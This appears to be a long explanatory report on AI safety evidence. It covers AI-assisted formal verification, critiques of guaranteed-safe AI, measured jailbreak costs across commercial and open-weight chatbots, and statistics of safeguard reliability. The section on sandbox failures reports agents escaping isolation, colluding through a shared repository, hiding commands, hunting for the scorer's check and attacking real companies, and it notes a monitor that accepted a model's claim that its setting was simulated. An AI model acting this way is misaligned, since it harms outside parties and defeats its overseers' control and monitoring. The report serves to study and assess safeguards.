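In October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel from MIT, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. With Claude Code writing proofs, the work took 102 days, including building the framework. If both researchers worked on it full-time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, a kernel of similar size. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties. The researchers also contributed a good deal, designing the overall plan and writing prompts that totaled about three times the length of the paper.

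The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4. That is too long for a human to review, but the proof checker can check it, so an AI's clumsy proof is as good as an elegant one. The project also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) needed even less human help. They gave an AI agent one lemma at a time and returned the proof checker's error messages after each failed attempt, for up to 30 tries. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. It also proved all 318 theorems in another library, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. The surrounding software had to block some shortcuts, such as a command that marks a lemma as finished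 without a proof. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas were already public, and the model may have seen them in training, so the perfect score probably overstates its ability. This concern applies much less to the new proof of xv6.

The savings in money are less certain. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that the AI fees for proving seL4 would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on 70,000 to 140,000 goals at $12.60 each. If a person-year costs $200,000, the 20 person-years spent on the original proof cost $4 million, so the saving would be useful but not revolutionary. The estimate also assumes that the AI can prove every goal, but the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved at most 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark.

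Other systems are much cheaper to run. For the system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), fees for the proof phase averaged $0.36 on one benchmark and $1.03 on another. At a dollar a goal, proving seL4's goals would cost $70,000 to $140,000 if they were no harder than those in the benchmarks. By October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) had reported a system that solved the most problems on all five of its benchmarks and cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest rival.

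In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to turn a 166-page OpenAI paper into a machine-checked proof. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook calls this a cost reduction of four orders of magnitude, but he compares hours of human labor with elapsed hours and leaves out the cost of computing. His estimate of the human hours also depends on a guess that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page. The reduction would still be large even if he were off by a factor of 100.

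Deciding what to prove is still hard. Ammann describes how programmers used AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. That guarantee is valuable to anyone who stores data, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem does not show that the library compresses anything.

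Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out a similar gap in the xv6 theorem. The theorem limits what the computer may print but does not require it to print anything, so a machine that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. They ran the system to confirm that it does respond. Silence is an acceptable safe state for a teaching kernel but would be dangerous in a pacemaker.

### The unproved parts

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its world model and specification are unproved. Hatfield-Dodds tells its advocates that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its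 landing software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a billion if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The proof has no bearing on what happens then, so the overall guarantee has to allow for the worst:

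0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

If there is a 1% chance that the model behind a safety proof is wrong, the proof can guarantee only that the risk of disaster is at most about 1%. Lowering the risk calculated in the proof to one in a trillion would leave that limit at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve it. The true risk may be far lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to disaster. If it did so one time in a thousand, the risk would be about one in 100,000. But that one-in-a-thousand figure would have to come from tests and experience, the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

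Dalrymple and colleagues accept the principle and, in a footnote, give a version of the calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers *n* steps supports only (1 − ε)^*n* confidence that the system stays safe. With ε at 0.1%, that comes to 37% after 1,000 steps.

They answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine those assumptions. This seems logically right to me, but being able to examine the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true.

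The xv6 project illustrates both points. Its proof relied on the official model of the RISC-V processor, which had a bug. The bug had gone unnoticed even though the model was published and digital hardware is about as easy to model as anything. But because the model was explicit, Kaashoek and Zeldovich could find the bug and fix it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, because an operator can verify the next few steps, look at the results and verify again. The monitor helps if the model goes wrong gradually or visibly, but not if the first sign of the error is an accident.

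Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. The co-author replies that a proof can establish a limit on the failure rate, such as 1%, and that guaranteed safe AI does not promise complete safety. This is a fair defense of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a weaker defense of Tegmark's claim about the laws of physics. In their joint paper, they concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

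The dispute over DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, is largely about which specification to use. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the ban covers a fixed list of sequences, a program can enforce it by comparing sequences against the list. Hatfield-Dodds takes the proposal to require proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The co-author suggests an intermediate rule that treats a virus as dangerous if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This rule would also flag some helpful gene therapies, and the co-author admits that the full scheme is too hard for now.

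Dalrymple and colleagues make a more ambitious argument that good world models must be possible. They reason that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough to model. But the AI's model might be one no human could audit. They acknowledge elsewhere that a model of human behavior may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong.

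Even a correct proof might not stop an AI from hiding a message in its answer. If 1,024 different schedules all pass the verifier, the AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing among them. The co-author would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. But few practical problems have a single correct answer, and for the rest the co-author would settle for a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

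The co-author does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It suits areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people will stay within such areas. Explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and a user can turn a safe advisory tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and then carries that action out.

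### ARIA's change of course

In 2024, a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched its Safeguarded AI program to test the idea on real systems, under David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper. The program was meant to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

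ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it abandoned an £18 million effort to develop specialized AI for the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems but allowed the first-phase projects to finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access, but developers had made high-risk AI openly available without waiting for one.

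Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA is funding eight projects that use AI to write verified security software, and an independent team attacks the results. Possible applications still include certified controllers with a monitor and a backup in fields such as energy and transport.

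ARIA moved its money before anyone had tried to verify an AI-run power grid at full scale, so the evidence for provable safety still comes mostly from software. The world model is also easiest to get right for software, and a proof there can strengthen a safeguard that AI developers already use. One of the eight projects, for example, concerns the containment of AI agents.

The xv6 proof illustrates what verified containment can offer. It guarantees that an unknown program run in the kernel's sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it has been given. After a restart, the machine behaves normally again. But the program can print anything in the meantime, and the proof does not rule out that it could read another program's secrets. If the program were an AI agent, the proof would protect the computer from it, but the person reading the screen would need other safeguards.

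## How well do the safeguards on today's AI systems hold?

Engineers have proved very little about today's chatbots and agents, so the evidence about their safeguards comes mostly from accidents and attacks. The leading models usually refuse when someone asks outright for help with a weapon, but how hard it is to get around that refusal depends heavily on which company built the model.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A *universal jailbreak* works across a class of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because somebody building a weapon has many questions, and a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use to them.

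### The price of a jailbreak

The most detailed public comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the flagship models of four companies in summer 2026. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then built a toolkit that assembles jailbreaks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources.

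The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so the toolkit drew 1,000 combinations at random and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per area. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed this second round were tested on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in an area, or 75%.

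| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

$14,000 is more than 200 times $58. Expertise also made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited weak points that the random search had already exposed.

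FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area alone at $24. (It also says that the $58 attack worked in every area. The technical report requires success in only one, and the expert found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.)

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, whereas the other two are measured costs. FAR.AI calculated it because nobody found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no cost to measure. The bound depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. The true cost by this method could be far higher, but an attacker with a better method might pay less.

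Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their cost estimates assume that the attacker already has their toolkit, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. They checked whether the models' answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

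Another weakness is that the automated judges used to identify harmful answers missed many of them, which makes the count of jailbreaks too low. When people relabeled 600 answers, they found that the judges had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In biology, the judges missed about a third. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

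The misses are probably spread unevenly, since the previous Grok model had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, Grok 4.5's zero in biology is less reassuring than it looks. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more reliable because they also cover cyberattacks, where the judges missed only 11%.

The public's safety may depend more on the model with the weakest safeguards than on the one with the strongest. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another. Anthropic's spending on safeguards does little to stop an attacker who can get equally good help from a competitor.

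### Government investigators try it

In the spring of 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover. They tried to get two of the platforms to plan a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours.

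*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prepared prompts from published research, which failed on every platform. They then improvised, choosing each message based on the last reply. GAO describes the methods that worked as common and has not published them.

GAO also checked whether the answers were any good, which most tests of chatbots don't do. Its staff visited suggested locations, looked into whether they could buy the materials, and consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist. They built nothing, and for reasons of safety and time they could not verify every step. The information was not new, but GAO is concerned that the platforms turned it into a plan within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months.

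Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company analyzed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. It found that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and the rest to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its policies.

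GAO obtained a viable plan even though OpenAI considered only three of the 325 responses, less than 1%, unacceptable. Either those three contained most of the important information, or the investigators assembled the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable individually. The second possibility would be harder to fix, because a filter that judges each answer separately would find nothing to block.

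GAO succeeded against ChatGPT and Claude, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI sent fixed scripts and counted an attack only if it worked on three-quarters of the requests in an area. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, and its investigators could change course whenever a prompt failed. They probably also tested different versions of the models, and all four companies say their products have improved since the spring.

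GAO's results cannot be used to rank the companies because they include only one test per platform and replace the names with letters. They do show that a patient person can still get past safeguards that score well against a standard set of attacks.

Users don't seem to need much patience to get harmful help from the least protected chatbots. In March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of 10 popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the 10 helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that two of them, Perplexity and Meta AI, did so in virtually every exchange.

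### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI's comparison covers models that run on their developers' computers. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, which are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Anyone who has a model's weights can bypass most of its safeguards. Filters, monitors and account suspensions are separate from the model, so a person who runs a private copy can leave them out. Trained refusal comes with the weights, but further training can change any trained behavior. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a growing body of research in which people bypassed the safeguards of open-weight models through further training and other methods. The developer of a hosted model can notice an attack and fix the weakness for all users the same day, but nobody can recall or repair a copy that is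 already on someone else's computer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, had weak safeguards even with its weights unchanged. When Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested it for *Security Stress Test*, it refused every direct harmful request, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area. None took more than two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest took 15 minutes because a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes.

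The attacks went through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters and still can, but it cannot add them to downloaded copies of the model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write many of the harmful requests for their comparison. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, since commercial models often refused.

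Open-weight models can resist jailbreaks as well as hosted models do. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for jailbreak resistance. Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 99, slightly above the best hosted model, while DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model, scored 52. But these scores apply to the models as their developers released them, and someone willing to retrain a Qwen3.5 model may find its safeguards easy to remove.

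### When the sandbox fails

The tests so far concern people who misuse a chatbot. In 2026, AI agents also broke into the computers of other organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. They did this during cybersecurity tests, in which developers give an agent a hacking exercise in a sandbox to see how capable it is.

The largest incident happened in July, after OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

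Several barriers failed:

- The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, which was not built to keep users' activity separate. Some began leaving messages there. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- The sandbox was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI said that its models had found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*.
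- The agents' training did not hold them back. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though their recorded reasoning acknowledged that this was outside their task.
- The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

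The agents seem to have attacked to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises. They held the answers back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. This expectation gave hundreds of agents a reason to look for the check, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented it.

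OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, and the company later found a fourth. The models did not have to escape the test environment this time, because a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. An outside partner had built the environment, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

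| Model | Barrier around the model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Isolation, misconfigured | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Isolation, misconfigured | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Isolation, misconfigured | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realizing that they were real |
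| Claude Mythos 5 | Isolation, misconfigured | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |

Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in tests that measure what a model can do. That left the models' own training as the only safeguard, and it failed in a different way each time. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. The internal model stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

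In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by the models. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favored finishing the task. Anthropic still believes working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is probably true. At OpenAI, however, the isolation was working until the agents found a way through it.

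In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. This was not a sandbox failure, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

Anthropic was slow to notice its own incidents. The one involving Opus 4.6 happened in January but was not discovered until August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

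### Progress since 2025

Companies that have worked on their safeguards against misuse have made them much harder to beat. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of the AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The testers still broke every system they tried.

Scores in *aiXamine* also rose, from 71 for Claude 3.5 to 98 for Claude 4.5, from 51 for GPT-4o to 90 for GPT-5, and from 47 for Grok 3 to 78 for Grok 4.1. Most of these models do well against fixed attacks, so the adaptive attack shows the differences between them more clearly. On that test, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 75, Grok 4.1 38 and Gemini 3 20. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also lead in FAR.AI's comparison, although the two studies used different attacks and model versions.

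More capable models are not automatically safer. Davies reports that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, and attributes gains in resistance to engineering effort. Timm and colleagues likewise credit the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs.

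Anthropic had published results for an early version a few months before. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that February, 339 people tried to get past the classifiers, and four of them completed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. So the classifiers removed most of the risk from routine attacks but did not stop the most successful participants. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on such defenses for a decade and was pessimistic about them until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

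The other developers could copy much of this because the methods are public, but some have been slow to do so. Grok 4.5 fixed its predecessor's weakness in biology but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four areas. DeepSeek released a new model that was still vulnerable to an old public jailbreak.

Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

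There is less evidence of progress on agents. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but 30% is far too high for training to be the last barrier. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet.

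Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding products would have stopped two. The company says its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior. These were tests on known cases, none of which Anthropic had anticipated in its testing before release.

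Another set of monitors, which review a model's recorded reasoning afterward, missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

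## How can the reliability of a safeguard be measured?

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5, and none was a universal jailbreak. Finding no failures puts an upper limit on how often a safeguard is likely to fail, and that limit depends on the number of tests. The result does not prove that no universal jailbreak exists.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the limit, statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be while still giving a clean record 5% of the time:

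(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the failure rate after a run of tests with no failures is 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 0.1%, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. Statisticians therefore say that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

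Each failure during testing increases the number of tests needed to show that a system is reliable. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 tests if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three.

The rule also requires testers to notice every failure. The automated judges in FAR.AI's study missed 23.6% of harmful answers. With judges like that, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit of about 0.13% on the failure rate, assuming the misses are spread evenly.

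A clean test result is weaker evidence that a safeguard is reliable when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a developer claims that a new model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of such prompts, down from 1%. A clean result on all 520 is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for the claim. If the claimed drop is from 0.1% to 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a model with the higher rate would still get one 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but about a thousand times too small for rare ones.

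### Failures too rare to test for

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

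If there were deaths, the cars would have to go much farther. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

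Designers of the most critical aircraft systems aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Faster testing can shorten the wait more if the program receives few inputs in normal use. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is about 16 months. Flight software receives 10 or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would be no faster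 than normal use.

Programmers can try to predict a finished program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli did this for an experiment in which removing the first few bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would also take about 340,000 years, by coincidence the same figure as before.

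Further testing yields smaller gains in reliability because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a command-and-control system that needed 12 times as much testing in total to run 3.7 times as long between failures. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

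Littlewood and Strigini offer another way to think about a clean record. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one-in-10 chance of running another 9,000. An observer can give it even odds of running a billion more hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without a failure.

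### What other evidence can add

In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini agrees that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion holds if miles without an accident are the only evidence and if the car and the way people use it stay the same.

Littlewood and Strigini find that most other evidence is weaker than engineers would like. For example, if a company's methods have produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about the methods, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 10 successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next program will not be reliable enough.

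Bridge builders can rely on safety margins because a bridge that holds 100 tons will also hold 50. Filters offer no similar assurance, since one that blocks a dangerous request may pass the same request with one word changed. With software, it does help to keep the design simple or to make only small changes to a trusted one. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind, but Littlewood and Strigini think the improvement would be modest.

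Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software may be possible. Until a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But engineers could know this only after many switches had been in service for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini advise avoiding designs that need such reliability from complex software. British nuclear guidance did this by ruling out any assumed failure rate below one in 10,000 demands.

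According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Proof has improved more since 1993 than any other kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that year that proof could not give practically complete assurance for any real problem. The verified operating-system kernels described earlier arguably changed that.

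A partial proof can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proves a program correct on most inputs and tests it on the rest. For example, suppose the proof covers all but one in a million uses, and the goal is an overall failure rate below one in a billion. The program can then fail on up to one in 1,000 of the remaining uses. About 3,000 failure-free tests on those uses would be enough, compared with 3 billion without the proof. This reduction depends on knowing how often the unproved uses occur, and attackers can make them occur more often.

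### Why attackers break the statistics

The rule of three applies only if the inputs a safeguard receives in use resemble those in its tests. *Average-case reliability* is how often a safeguard works across a typical mix of uses. *Worst-case reliability* is how well it works on the input it handles worst.

Attackers look for the worst case, and they can also repeat themselves. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

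1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%, the figure mentioned earlier. A safeguard with a 0.1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, but an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through it. Passing every test therefore gives little assurance against someone who can make as many attempts as the testers did.

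Whether an attacker can do so depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The operator might suspend the account, or the attacker might have to restart a long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the general point that a clean record limits the risk from a repeated campaign only when combined with a model of how failures set the attacker back.

Amer and colleagues express the difference between ordinary and hostile use as a lower bound on expected loss. Suppose a fraction α of all uses are adversarial, the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output does at least λ of harm. If no use has a negative loss, then

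expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in a million is adversarial, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs society at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use. For a service with 100 million uses a day, that is at least $5 million a day. Halving the filter's error rate on ordinary requests would not reduce the loss from adversarial uses.

The inequality shows which quantities to measure. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, can estimate σ for the methods they try. The other two quantities are harder to estimate, and the share of hostile uses may also rise once people learn that attacks succeed.

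Testers can get more evidence from each attempt by working as skilled attackers do. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one.

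### Forecasting rare failures

A safety test may use a few thousand prompts, while the most popular chatbots process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from a small sample, even one that contains no failures.

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each prompt, then look at how the highest probability grows as the sample of prompts gets larger.

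Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10^4 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^3. The tenfold increase in prompts cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a quarter, the exponent will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 50 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the 10 riskiest prompts in the sample.

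A test of the method used older Claude models and requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method's forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

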